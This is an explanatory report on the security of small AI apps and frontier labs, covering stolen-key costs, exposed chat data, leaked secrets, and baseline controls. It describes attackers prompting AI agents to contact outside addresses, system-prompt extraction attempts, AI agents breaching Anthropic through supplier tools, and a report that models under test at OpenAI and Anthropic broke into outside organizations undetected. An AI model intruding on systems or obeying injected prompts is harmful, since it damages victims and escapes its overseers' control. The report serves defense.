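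*Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, by GreyNoise, which sells data about internet scanning, reports 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers from October 2025 to January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions (88%) in eleven days from 28 December. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 models. The likely aim was to find misconfigured routers that would give a stranger access to paid models. Both addresses had a history of attacks on other software.

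A smaller campaign tried to make servers contact an outside address. GreyNoise attributes it to security researchers or bug hunters, but the total of 91,403 "attack sessions" includes it.

One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses, with 30,514 sessions, is the server that Pillar identifies as the marketplace's tester. The two companies therefore confirm each other's finding that somebody was testing AI servers on a large scale, but their totals shouldn't be added together as if they came from different attackers.

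Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (2026) covers more kinds of software, including Flowise, Langflow, Chroma and LiteLLM, but gives no session counts. It is the most useful of the three on what attackers do once they are inside. Some attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, which earn money even on a server with no valuable key. One hid its program in a folder named like those of the coding tool Claude Code, where an administrator might overlook it.

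Other attackers sent AI agents prompts that apparently told them to contact an outside address. If an agent did so, the attacker knew the agent could run commands. Wiz recorded the resulting commands but not the prompts, which it reconstructed from similar attacks.

Honeypots show that attackers look for open AI services, and they record what attackers try first. They can't show how many real servers attackers have taken over, because a honeypot is built to let attackers in. The number of sessions is also a poor measure of danger, since one machine can produce 50,000 of them by sending "hi". None of the three studies imitated a wrapper's hosted backend, so they provide no evidence about whether criminals read chat histories there.

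### What one stolen key can cost

The cost of a stolen key is the number of tokens the thief uses per hour, times the price per token, times the hours until somebody stops the thief.

Suppose the wellness app uses Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out how fast customers may use it, and the limit depends on the customer's tier. On the middle tier, Build, an account can send 1.5 million input tokens and receive 300,000 output tokens a minute. Over an hour that makes:

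- 90 million input tokens × $8 per million = $720
- 18 million output tokens × $40 per million = $720

A thief running at full speed would therefore spend $1,440 an hour. If the developer noticed after a day, the bill would be $34,560. Anthropic also caps how much each tier can spend in a calendar month, which changes the result a great deal for small accounts:

| Tier | Most a thief could spend per hour | After 24 hours, with no cap | Monthly cap | Time to reach the cap |
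|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $480 | $11,520 | $500 | 63 minutes |
| Build | $1,440 | $34,560 | $1,000 | 42 minutes |
| Scale | $3,840 | $92,160 | $200,000 | 52 hours |

A real thief may not keep up full speed, but each group of models has its own limits, so a thief could use several groups at once and spend faster.

On the Build tier, the cap reduces the day's loss from $34,560 to $1,000. On the Scale tier, it makes no difference in the first two days. The Custom tier, above Scale, has no monthly cap. Accounts can move up a tier automatically as their use grows, so a successful small app may lose most of this protection without its developer choosing to. The developer can set a lower limit, which would be wise.

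When an account reaches its spending cap, the app's AI features stop for every user until the next month, unless the developer gets a higher limit. A thief could therefore disable them in under an hour, though for most small teams that is still much better than paying for the stolen usage.

Spending caps also take effect with a delay. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced that Google's caps take about ten minutes to act and that customers pay for any usage in the meantime. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a hard limit, which blocks requests, from a spend alert, which only sends a notification. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported learning from support that the project limits they had relied on only sent notifications.

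### The bills people report

Okta lists three cases from 2026: $600,000 for METR, a $25,000 bill for a software architect, and nearly $1 million for an unnamed organization. Unit 42 probably handled the last case, since Okta and Unit 42 describe the same amount.

Other victims have described their experiences online. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* covers three developers in Mexico who normally paid $180 a month. Three more cases come from Google's developer forum. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, the key was in the code of a small prototype that nobody had used for months. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* concerns a family tire shop in Brazil whose old Maps key had become a Gemini key. The user in *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike* made a key during a Google training session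 and says they never shared it.

| Whose account | Cost | Period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's client | Nearly $1 million | Not stated | Unknown |
| METR | About $600,000, in donated credits | Three weeks | About $1,200 |
| Three developers in Mexico | About $82,000 | Two days | About $1,700 |
| Software architect | $25,000 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Tire shop | $14,000 | Not stated | Unknown |
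| User with a key from a training session | $6,909 | About a month | About $10 |
| Owner of the idle prototype | About $6,000 | 40 minutes | About $9,000 |

METR and the Mexican team averaged close to the $1,440 an hour calculated for the Build tier, so the calculation gives a realistic order of magnitude. Charges on the idle prototype grew much faster, at about $150 a minute. At that rate, even a spending cap of zero would have let through about $1,500 because of Google's ten-minute delay.

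In the slowest case, the thief sent over a billion requests. Google rejected 99% of them for exceeding the rate limit, but the remaining 1% still cost $6,909.

These bills can't show what a typical theft costs, because people rarely post about small losses. Most of the figures also come from the victims themselves. Still, one such bill can put a three-person company out of business. Unit 42 warns that victims have very little chance of recovering the money and that some smaller businesses could go bankrupt. Google's support told the user with the training key that use not caused by an error on Google's side is generally considered "valid usage".

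Even owners who are watching may not see the cost in time, because billing data can lag. The tire shop's took ten hours to appear. Providers sometimes act before the owner does. Google suspended the idle prototype shortly after the spike, and according to Okta, some providers log affected users out and remove their payment cards.

Articles on LLMjacking still often repeat Sysdig's May 2024 figure of $46,000 a day. It was a worst-case estimate for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, not a bill anyone received. Sysdig assumed 500,000 tokens a minute at an average of $0.016 per thousand, all day, in four Amazon regions at once, which comes to $46,080. Four months later it raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for a more expensive model. The same assumption of continuous use at full speed gives $92,160 a day for one Scale account in late 2026.

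### Has anyone used leaked chats against users?

There is very little documented misuse of leaked conversations against users. Reports on the large exposures, including Chat & Ask AI, Vyro, 302.ai and the two companion apps, identify no user who was blackmailed, defrauded or harassed with them. The confirmed misuse of leaked prompts involves credentials, such as the Amazon keys that thieves took from prompts Dragos had planted.

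This is only weak evidence that users haven't been harmed. A person who receives a threat that mentions their sexual chats may not know which app leaked them, and has strong reasons not to talk about it. A scammer who learns from a chat that someone has debts doesn't need to reveal the source.

Criminals can also access chats without any mistake by the app, by replaying session tokens stolen by malware. In Okta's sample of stolen data, 31 session tokens for Character.ai, a companion chatbot service, and 25 for Poe, which offers models from several companies, had not expired. Of the 44,791 JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) in the data, which were for services of all kinds, 17.7% contained a name, email address or phone number in readable form. A scammer can learn from such a token who someone is and which service they use, even after it expires.

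Okta's conclusion that most infected machines held AI-related tokens is less alarming than it sounds because it counts Google's login tokens, which were on 71% of the machines and work for all of Google's services.

### What the company loses besides money

A copied system prompt can give a competitor some of the work that sets a wrapper apart from other apps. Cohen and Fogel observed attempts to extract system prompts, among other techniques. There is no known case of a rival using a copied prompt, and a competent developer could often write a similar one in a few days, so the damage is probably modest for most apps.

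Stolen customer credentials, such as the passwords that Orca's researchers found in support tickets, are more serious because the damage spreads to systems the developer doesn't run. A stolen AI account can also make its owner look responsible for someone else's crime. Kirk notes that attacks made through stolen accounts are much harder to trace.

The largest losses could come from a gateway, a router that a team runs for itself with a program such as LiteLLM. The gateway holds the team's keys for every provider, so that each app doesn't need its own copies, and a master key controls the whole system. Anyone who takes over the gateway gets all of the keys, and perhaps also access to the databases and tools connected to it.

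Wiz saw attackers exploit two flaws in LiteLLM on its decoys. The first gave visitors unrestricted access when the program failed to verify their tokens. The second was in a feature for testing connections to outside tools, which ran whatever command the test specified. Attackers used it to run a script that downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner, then sent back a valid reply so that the test appeared to succeed. Some attackers also read the master key from the running program's memory because it was not stored in any file.

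Evidence of attacks on the second flaw goes beyond decoys. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Wiz also cites outside researchers who connect the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with one in another component and need no login.

Fishbein found gateways of this type open on the internet. One listed 35 models from several providers, and others offered only Claude models. Fishbein takes the lists as proof that the keys behind them worked, but sent no prompts to confirm it.

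A well-protected gateway can still be compromised through its own software. The consulting firm KPMG cites a news report that attributes the malicious versions of LiteLLM published in March 2026 to a group called TeamPCP. The 95 million downloads in the report's headline are for the package as a whole, and the number of developers who installed a malicious version must be far smaller.

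## Are small AI companies less secure than frontier labs?

Most of the companies that left chats or files open in the cases so far were small or little known. These cases can't show that small AI companies are less secure than frontier labs (the few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), because a list of bad cases leaves out every small company that made no mistake.

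Nobody seems to have published a study that measures security in the same way at small AI companies, frontier labs and ordinary software companies. Without the ordinary companies, a study couldn't show whether a small AI company fails because it is small or because it works with AI. Existing studies measure one group or mix several together, so comparisons between them are rough.

### AI apps and other apps

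Cybernews, which found most of the open logs and buckets described earlier, has also searched apps for hardcoded secrets, which are keys and similar strings that developers leave in an app's code. According to TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*, Cybernews started with 1.8 million apps on Google Play, examined the 38,630 that explicitly claim AI features, and found at least one secret in 72% of them. SC Media's *Android AI apps expose millions of files due to hardcoded secrets* reports that the average was 5.1 secrets per app and that over 81% of the secrets belonged to Google's cloud services.

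Cybernews also searched 156,000 iPhone apps of every kind and found 815,000 secrets, with at least one in 71% of the apps, according to Malwarebytes' *Research on iOS apps shows widespread exposure of secrets* (2025). The sample was a random 8% of the App Store, according to rAVe's *Cybernews Study Finds 71% of iOS Apps Leak Sensitive Data*. By this measure, AI apps look no worse than others.

But both percentages count many strings that aren't really secret. iHLS lists cloud project identifiers and service addresses among the "secrets" in the Android AI apps, and any app built on Firebase has to contain those. Cybernews said that most of the iPhone secrets could be disregarded because criminals can't use them, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of iOS apps found to expose user data*. Only 19 of the 815,000 were secret keys that would let a thief control a company's transactions on Stripe,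 a payment service. The percentages may be similar mostly because AI apps and other apps use the same cloud services.

Two more scans of Android apps show how much the result depends on what counts as a secret. BetaNews' *Thousands of Android apps leak hard-coded secrets* (2022) covers an older Cybernews scan of all kinds of apps. RedHunt Labs' *The Current State of Security, Privacy and Attack Surface on Android* describes a search for 314 types of secret and counts only those the company could link directly to an app.

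| Who scanned | Apps | Apps with at least one secret | Secrets per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | 38,630 Android apps that claim AI features | 72% | 5.1 |
| Cybernews | About 156,000 random iPhone apps, 2025 | 71% | 5.2 |
| Cybernews | Over 33,000 Android apps, 2022 | Over half | About 3.8 |
| RedHunt Labs | 30,000 Android apps | 9% | Not stated |

The two Android scans by Cybernews look like the fairest comparison, since they share a platform and a company. They suggest that AI apps are somewhat worse, at 72% against "over half", but Cybernews may have added new types of secret to its search since 2022, and apps may have come to rely more on Google's cloud. The 2025 iPhone scan supports an explanation of this kind, because it had already found 71% without focusing on AI. Cybernews could settle the question by running the same search on the Android apps in its pool that don't claim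 AI features.

AI apps do look worse in how much data they exposed. In the iPhone scan, 836 of almost 83,000 storage addresses (1%) required no login, and they could leak more than 400 terabytes. In the Android scan of AI apps, hundreds of Google storage buckets out of thousands were open, probably at least 2%. They exposed over 730 terabytes from a quarter as many apps, or about seven times as much data per app.

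The likely reason is that AI image and video apps keep very large files. Codeway's video app alone had more than 12 terabytes in its bucket. A few buckets of that size could account for much of the gap, so the total is weak evidence of how careful a typical AI developer is. TechRadar also reports that hundreds of the Firebase databases showed clear signs of automated compromise. This is some of the best evidence that strangers have entered the databases behind small apps, though the report doesn't show what they took.

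### Leading AI companies on GitHub

Companies can also leak secrets outside their apps. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, covers the private companies in the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent AI firms. Wiz left out the few with no presence on GitHub and found that 65% of the rest had leaked working or otherwise verified secrets. Together, the companies with leaks were worth over $400 billion.

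Many scanners check only a company's own public code. Wiz also searched older versions of files, deleted copies of projects, automated build logs and the personal accounts of people who seemed to work at each company. It looked for types of key that other scanners often miss, such as those for the AI search company Perplexity.

Some of the leaks were serious. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI apps, leaked keys that gave permission to manage its account on its own monitoring service and list the account's members. At a company that Wiz doesn't name, a token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Employees' keys for a service that tracks training runs also exposed the training data for many of the company's private models.

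Wiz didn't check a comparison group, so its 65% figure can't show whether AI companies are worse than others. Leaked secrets are common on GitHub generally. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites a count of nearly 29 million secrets leaked in 2025, up 34% in a year. The count comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets.

Wiz's findings don't show whether small companies are less secure, because the Forbes list includes Anthropic as well as much smaller companies and Wiz doesn't separate them. Larger companies also have more developers who could leak a key. If 2% of developers have at some point published a working key, a company with 10 developers would have an 18% chance of at least one leak, and a company with 100 equally careful developers would have an 87% chance.

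Wiz found one company with 60 public projects, 28 members and no leaks, and takes this as a sign that the company manages its secrets well. That may be right, but at the 2% rate a company with 28 developers would have a 57% chance of having no leaks, so it could also have been lucky. Another company, with 14 members and no public projects of its own, had leaked a secret, presumably through somebody's personal account.

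### What went wrong at Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier labs have made some of the same mistakes as the wrappers. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could request from Anthropic's website system in March 2026. The system made every upload public unless someone marked it private. The files included drafts about an unreleased model, plans for a private retreat for European chief executives, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic secured the files on the day *Fortune* told it about them, and blamed human error in configuring an outside company's tool.

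Five days later Anthropic leaked about 500,000 lines of source code from its coding tool, Claude Code. Someone had apparently published the original code along with the finished program. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, notes that an early version had leaked its code in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic said that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. If so, those safeguards failed to catch a mistake the company had made before. App developers make similar packaging errors. According to the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025*, researchers found that apps often include internal documentation by accident.

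The October 2026 intrusion was harder to carry out. Cathedral, a security startup, ran AI agents against Anthropic under the lab's program for reporting flaws. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, hiring and IT. They reached salary data, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic says they also reached some customers' contact details and basic account records, but not conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

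Cathedral says it breached Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours, but Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into the lab's own software, then turned to the business tools, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral disclosed everything it did and how much the findings matter for national security. Cathedral has a commercial interest in the dispute. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that investors value it at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it.

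Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post* and judged that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that connecting outside software to company systems is risky for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

OpenAI has also had data exposed through a supplier. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a break-in at Mixpanel, which measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker took names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs. Mixpanel noticed on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days later. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. The announcement mentioned only customers of the developer service, but OpenAI added in December that some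 ChatGPT users had also been affected.

In May 2026 an attack on TanStack, a free software library, planted malicious code that infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code. That code also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them and made Mac users update their apps. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI had started adding protections after a March attack on Axios, another programming library. The two devices hadn't received them yet. CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) lists the French AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath among the other organizations whose software the campaign compromised, so the attack reached companies of quite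 different sizes.

### Comparing the failures

The table puts these five incidents beside three at smaller companies.

| Case | How outsiders could get in | What they could reach | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic website files | Files public by default | Drafts and images | Outsiders | Closed the same day |
| Claude Code | Code included in a release | About 500,000 lines of code | Outsiders | Anthropic promised new measures |
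| Anthropic business systems | Flaws in suppliers' software | Pay, staff messages, customer contacts | Anthropic's monitoring (partly) and Cathedral | Access cut the same day |
| OpenAI and Mixpanel | Break-in at a supplier | Names, emails, locations | Mixpanel | OpenAI told users and dropped the supplier |
| OpenAI and TanStack | Malicious code in a library | Credentials in internal code | OpenAI | New certificates, outside investigators |
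| Chat & Ask AI | A login that anyone could create | 300 million messages | An outsider | Fixed within hours |
| Vyro AI | No password on the logs | Prompts and session tokens | Outsiders | Open for at least nine weeks |
| WotNot | Public storage bucket | Passports, medical records | Outsiders | Closed over two months after a warning |

In the three small-company cases, outsiders could reach chats or identity documents without attacking anything. None of the five lab incidents exposed conversations between users and a model. Three of them required someone to break into a supplier or compromise its software. The other two resulted from ordinary carelessness, and the one involving website files was almost the same mistake as leaving a storage bucket open.

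The labs were also better at noticing problems. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and OpenAI identified its infected devices itself. In all three cases involving smaller companies, the company learned of the problem from an outsider. It is less clear that the labs were faster at fixing problems. Codeway fixed Chat & Ask AI about as quickly as Anthropic secured its files, so a smaller company can respond quickly once somebody warns it.

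This comparison relies heavily on what the labs say about themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic described the limits of each incident. Outsiders can't check most of those statements, but they can question them, whereas most of the smaller companies published nothing about how long their data was open or who else had read it.

Labs also fail in ways that wrappers can't. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were testing had broken into outside organizations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models entered three companies undetected, while The Record says OpenAI confirmed its role five days after the victim, Hugging Face, reported the intrusion. Labs also attract more determined intruders, since few wrappers have secrets worth the effort. In October, police arrested a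 person accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI, according to Tangermann.

On the evidence so far, small AI companies probably protect their users' conversations less well than the frontier labs do, and they take longer to discover problems. The size of the gap in protection is unknown. The labs may still not be secure enough, since they hold far more data and face stronger attackers.

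### Which failures become public

Publicly reported cases are a biased sample of security failures at both small AI companies and frontier labs, because researchers look where it is easy to look. Anyone can download a phone app, search GitHub or connect to an open database. These methods can't detect an intruder in a company's email, whatever the company's size, so they find careless settings much more often than skilled break-ins.

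Large companies also attract more people who search for flaws, partly because many of these companies pay for reports. The extra attention uncovers more flaws, but a paid report often stays private after the company fixes the flaw, so it isn't clear whether the number of public cases rises or falls overall. A small company with no address for reports can end up with more public cases, because a researcher who gets no answer may eventually publish.

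News coverage also skews the comparison. *Fortune* covered Anthropic's unpublished banners and logos because the company is famous and the files described a new model. If a five-person wrapper company had left the same kind of files open, no newspaper would have covered it. But a large leak of users' chats from a frontier lab would almost certainly make headlines, so the lack of one among these five incidents is slightly stronger evidence that none occurred than a lack of reports would be for an obscure app.

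The answer also depends on whether one counts total incidents or incidents per company. Small companies have had far more reported exposures in total, but there are tens of thousands of AI apps and only a handful of frontier labs. Anthropic had at least three publicly known security lapses in 2026, not counting incidents with its models. Hardly any wrapper is likely to have been in the news three times, so a per-company count would make Anthropic look worse than nearly all of them, mostly because of its size and fame.

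Finally, the firms that publish these counts sell security, so they would have little reason to publish a scan of 50 AI firms that found nothing. Wiz wrote that it began with the hypothesis that any AI company with enough activity on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets". To its credit, it also reported the companies without leaks. The leaks it found are probably real, since it checked them. The commercial motive has more effect on which companies get scanned and which percentage goes in the headline.

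### Why some companies are careless

Wiz researchers Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy blame speed, arguing in SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) that rapid development can easily outpace security controls. This is believable, but Wiz didn't measure how fast any company worked, so its study can't test the idea. The GitGuardian count offers indirect support, because code changes developers made with AI tools, notably Claude Code, leaked secrets at twice the rate of other changes. However, developers who use such tools may differ in other ways, such as having less experience.

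A lack of security staff would explain why outsiders so often discover the problem. There seems to be no public survey of how many small AI companies employ a security specialist, pay for audits or have a plan for incidents. The closest evidence is how they respond to warnings. Wiz reports that almost half of its messages to companies failed to arrive or got no answer, and that many companies had no official channel for receiving reports of flaws. Gao and colleagues also got mixed results when they emailed small app developers.

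The firms that Wiz contacted were among the world's most prominent private AI companies, so lack of money can't be the main reason they were hard to reach. An email address for security reports costs almost nothing, but someone has to think of setting it up and then read the messages. A shortage of staff may still explain the problem at a two-person wrapper company, where the developer who gets the warning also answers customers and fixes bugs.

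Insecure defaults are the best-supported explanation for these exposures. Intruder and Hou et al. both found that strangers could use a large share of Ollama servers but almost no copies of Open WebUI, which asks for a login. Many of the same people install both programs, so the difference in the software probably explains most of the gap. Even a well-funded lab, Anthropic, made the same mistake with its website files, which its software made public by default.

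Inexperience with servers is at most part of the explanation, and nobody has shown that it is worse in AI. Some cases fit the theory that AI companies are full of machine-learning researchers who know little about running servers, such as the Microsoft and METR researchers who left files and a server open by accident. However, building a wrapper takes no knowledge of machine learning, and developers of ordinary apps were leaving databases open in 2017. In 2022, the Cybernews scan found the most hardcoded secrets in apps for health and fitness, education, tools, lifestyle and business, according to BetaNews.

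The last explanation is that the developer gets the bill for a stolen API key and users bear the harm from copied chats, so a developer with little time will sensibly protect the key first. The evidence for this is thin, and some examples go against it. Within hours, Codeway fixed an exposure that mainly threatened its users, while many developers left their own AI accounts open to strangers for months after a warning. A better test would be to warn the same developers about both kinds of flaw and record which they fix first.

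## Which baseline controls would have prevented the documented cases?

Most of the failures so far came from a missing setting or a missing check on a server, and a developer can fix either without a security specialist. The table lists nine controls that a team of three could put in place. Nobody seems to have measured how long these take a small team, so the times are rough estimates for one developer who already knows the app.

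| Control | How it works | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| No open data stores | Every database, bucket and log needs a login, and each user can read only their own records | 1–2 days |
| Provider keys only on a server | The app sends prompts to the developer's server, which checks the user and then adds the key | 2–3 days |
| Expiring session tokens | The server refuses a token after an hour or so, and the app fetches a new one | Half a day |
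| Per-user limits and spending caps | The server cuts a user off after a daily allowance, and the provider cuts off the whole account at a set sum | 1 day |
| Private networks | Databases accept connections only from the developer's own machines | Half a day, sometimes a higher hosting fee |
| Short retention | A scheduled job deletes old prompts, replies and files | Half a day, and some lost debugging records |
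| Removing secrets | A filter takes out passwords and keys before text goes into a vector database or log | 1–2 days |
| Outside check before launch | Someone tries to read other people's data from outside | Half a day |
| Contact for security reports | The app publishes an email address, and somebody reads the mail | An hour, then a few minutes a week |

All nine would take one person about seven to ten working days.

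A login alone doesn't protect a chat database. 404 Media reported that Chat & Ask AI required a login, but anyone could create an account, so the database's access rules also have to limit each user to their own records. A private network can't protect Firebase and Supabase databases in this way, because they have to accept connections from users' phones. It suits stores that only the developer's machines need to reach, such as logs, message queues and vector databases.

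Per-user limits matter because a thief with a valid session token looks like a customer. Suppose the wellness app allows 50 messages a day, each with about 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, a message costs 2.4 + 2 = 4.4 cents, so one stolen token can cost the developer at most $2.20 a day. But if sign-up is free, a thief can open 500 accounts and spend $1,100 a day, so the developer's API account needs a spending cap too.

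Short retention mostly helps against a visitor who copies everything once. Users expect to find their old chats, so automatic deletion is easier to introduce for logs than for chat histories.

The filter for secrets is the least reliable of the nine controls. A program can spot most API keys because they begin with fixed characters, but Dana's password, Tulip-4471, could be mistaken for a product code. A language model would probably recognize it as a password from the words around it, but that requires sending the ticket to one more model.

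For the outside check, it helps to have someone who didn't build the app try to read and change another person's data, first with no account and then from a second account. Supabase customers can also inspect their row-level security rules directly. Naryzhnykh (2026), in *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security an AI app builder*, describes doing this with a single database query when taking over apps made with Lovable and similar tools.

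A contact address gives researchers a way to report flaws. Supabase (2026) reports that its own program had resolved 139 reports from 96 researchers, with a median of 8 hours to the first reply and 2 days to a fix, without paying for any of them. Chroma did not answer HiddenLayer for three months, and HiddenLayer then published the flaw with no fix available. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's flaw-hunting team will cut its deadline for publishing a flaw to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero is unlikely to contact a wrapper developer, but other researchers often copy its deadlines.

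### The cases, one by one

| Case | What would have stopped it | What would only have limited the harm | Would a check before launch have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat & Ask AI's chat database | Rules that limit users to their own records | Short retention | Yes, with a second account |
| Bondu's toy transcripts | The same | Short retention | Yes, with a second account |
| Supabase databases in UpGuard's survey | No open data stores | Short retention | Yes |
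| 302.ai's bucket | No open data stores | Short retention | Yes, if open at launch |
| Codeway's video app | No open data stores | Short retention | Yes, if open at launch |
| WotNot's bucket | No open data stores | Security contact | Yes, if open at launch |
| Vyro AI's logs | Login or private network | Expiring session tokens, security contact | Yes, if open at launch |
| Chattee and GiMe's message queue | Login or private network | Short retention | Yes, if open at launch |
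| DeepSeek's logs | Login or private network | Short retention | Yes, if open at launch |
| Support tickets that Orca found | Login or private network | Removing secrets | Yes, if open at launch |
| Chroma flaw that works without a login | Private network | Keeping other secrets off that server | No |
| iPhone apps that sent an API key | Key on a server that checks the user | Spending cap | Yes |
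| iPhone apps with an open server | Checking the user | Spending cap | Yes |
| METR's stolen key | Private network | Spending cap | Only if repeated |
| Google map keys that became Gemini keys | Nothing on the list | Spending cap | No |
| Malicious LiteLLM versions | Nothing on the list | Spending cap | No |
| Largest host theft that Dragos found | Nothing on the list | Removing secrets | No |
| Together AI's saved prompts | Nothing on the list | Removing secrets | No |
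| MiniMax's saved links | Nothing on the list | Sending fewer private links | No |
| NEAR AI's server | Nothing on the list | Removing secrets | No |
| Notion chats at Fireworks AI | Nothing on the list | Sending the host less text | No |

At least one of the baseline controls would have prevented 14 of the 21 documented cases. In ten of those 14, the developer only had to close a data store to public access. These shares don't apply to AI apps in general, because researchers found many of the cases by searching for open data stores.

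Five of the other seven happened at a model host, where the app's developer controls only which host to use and what to send. Simple measures that are not on the list would have helped with the remaining two. An owner can take a few minutes to restrict each Google key to the one service it is for. Developers who wait a week before installing a new software version avoid many malicious releases, because other people usually notice them first.

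A private network would have kept METR's thief out even after the login failed, so it is worth having both.

### Canary tokens as a defense

Developers can watch their own stores with canary tokens, which Dragos used to test other companies. The wellness app's developer could create a made-up user whose chat mentions a fake Amazon key, then put another fake key in the debugging log and a third in the storage bucket. Each key has to be different so that the developer can tell from an alert which store the thief copied. Setup takes perhaps an hour or two, and free services will generate the tokens.

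If the fake passage is in a vector database, the developer has to exclude it from the bot's searches. Otherwise the bot might give it to a customer who asks about passwords.

Fake keys are better bait than fake web links because security software may open links automatically, as MiniMax's did. A canary in a chat database detects only some intruders, but most of the exposed companies had no way to detect a visitor.

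### Do secure defaults work better than advice?

Three widely used products changed their defaults after waves of leaks:

- MongoDB databases used to accept connections from any address in many installations and asked for no password. Orca Security recalls that tens of thousands were publicly accessible in 2017. Version 3.6, released late that year, accepts connections only from its own machine until the owner changes a setting.
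- Elasticsearch turned on logins by default in version 8, in 2022, a change that UpGuard attributes to the frequency of leaks.
- Amazon's storage buckets were private from the start, and the leaks came from owners who opened them. Amazon added a second switch in 2018 that blocks public access, and since April 2023 that switch has been on for every new bucket.

Nobody seems to have counted open databases or buckets in the same way before and after any of these changes, so their effect is hard to measure. The changes didn't end the problem. ZDNet reported in July 2020 that an attacker had left ransom notes on about 22,900 MongoDB databases that had no password, nearly three years after the default changed. Vyro's Elasticsearch logs were open in 2025, three years after version 8, and so was GenNomis's Amazon bucket, two years after Amazon's last change. New defaults usually don't apply to existing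 installations, and any owner can switch the protection off.

Comparing Ollama with Open WebUI gives better evidence. Ollama has no login and is often open, while Open WebUI asks for a login and is rarely open.

The figures from Gao and colleagues give a weaker hint of the same kind. Among the apps they could exploit, 20 of the 27 hosted on Firebase (74%), which includes a login service, at least required a token, compared with 92 of the 155 with a custom server (59%). Samples this small could differ that much by chance.

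Advising developers has had poor results. Gao and colleagues sent developers warnings that included evidence from each app's own traffic and instructions for fixing the flaw, but 90 days later, more of the fully open apps were confirmed to be still open than had been fixed. The paper also cites research by Krause and colleagues in which developers knew about tools that find leaked keys but rarely used them.

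By January 2026, Supabase was also warning owners in the dashboard and by email about tables without row-level security. In September, UpGuard could still read tables in thousands of databases. There is no earlier count from the same survey to show whether the warnings reduced the number.

Secure defaults probably work better because a forgotten step then breaks the app, so the developer notices it.

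### What the platforms had changed by late 2026

Until 2026, Supabase gave both the anonymous and the logged-in role access to every new table. Only row-level security kept strangers out, and coding agents could create tables without it.

Supabase (2026) then announced that new tables would be unreachable through its public interface until the developer explicitly granted access, whichever tool created them. The company said it made the change because AI tools now create tables without human review. The rule became the default for new projects in stages from 30 May and was due to reach existing projects on 30 October. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) still gave that date ten days beforehand, and Abbi Labs' *Supabase RLS policy checker*, updated on 1 November, treats the change as having taken effect.

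The new rule doesn't close any of the databases that UpGuard found, because existing tables keep their old permissions. It also has a weak point in apps that agents write. When an app can't reach a new table, the error message names the missing permission and the command that grants it. Supabase intends this to help agents correct themselves, but an agent that runs the command without also writing row rules could open the table to everyone. Supabase tells developers to do both steps together and offers instructions that agents can load. The next survey of tables created after October will show whether agents follow them.

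Two smaller changes need no action from the developer. Supabase now automatically revokes secret keys of the new type when they are found in public code on GitHub. According to Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026), by April outsiders could also no longer use the app's public key to list a project's tables. They now have to guess the names or find them in the app's code, which is a minor obstacle.

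Firebase has safe defaults with an easy way around them. According to Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules*, a database created in the Firebase console refuses everyone until the developer changes the rules, and Google alerts owners whose rules are insecure. But Bulanek (2026), in *Firebase Security Rules Left Wide Open*, reports that the console still offers test mode next to production mode. (Bulanek's company sells penetration tests.)

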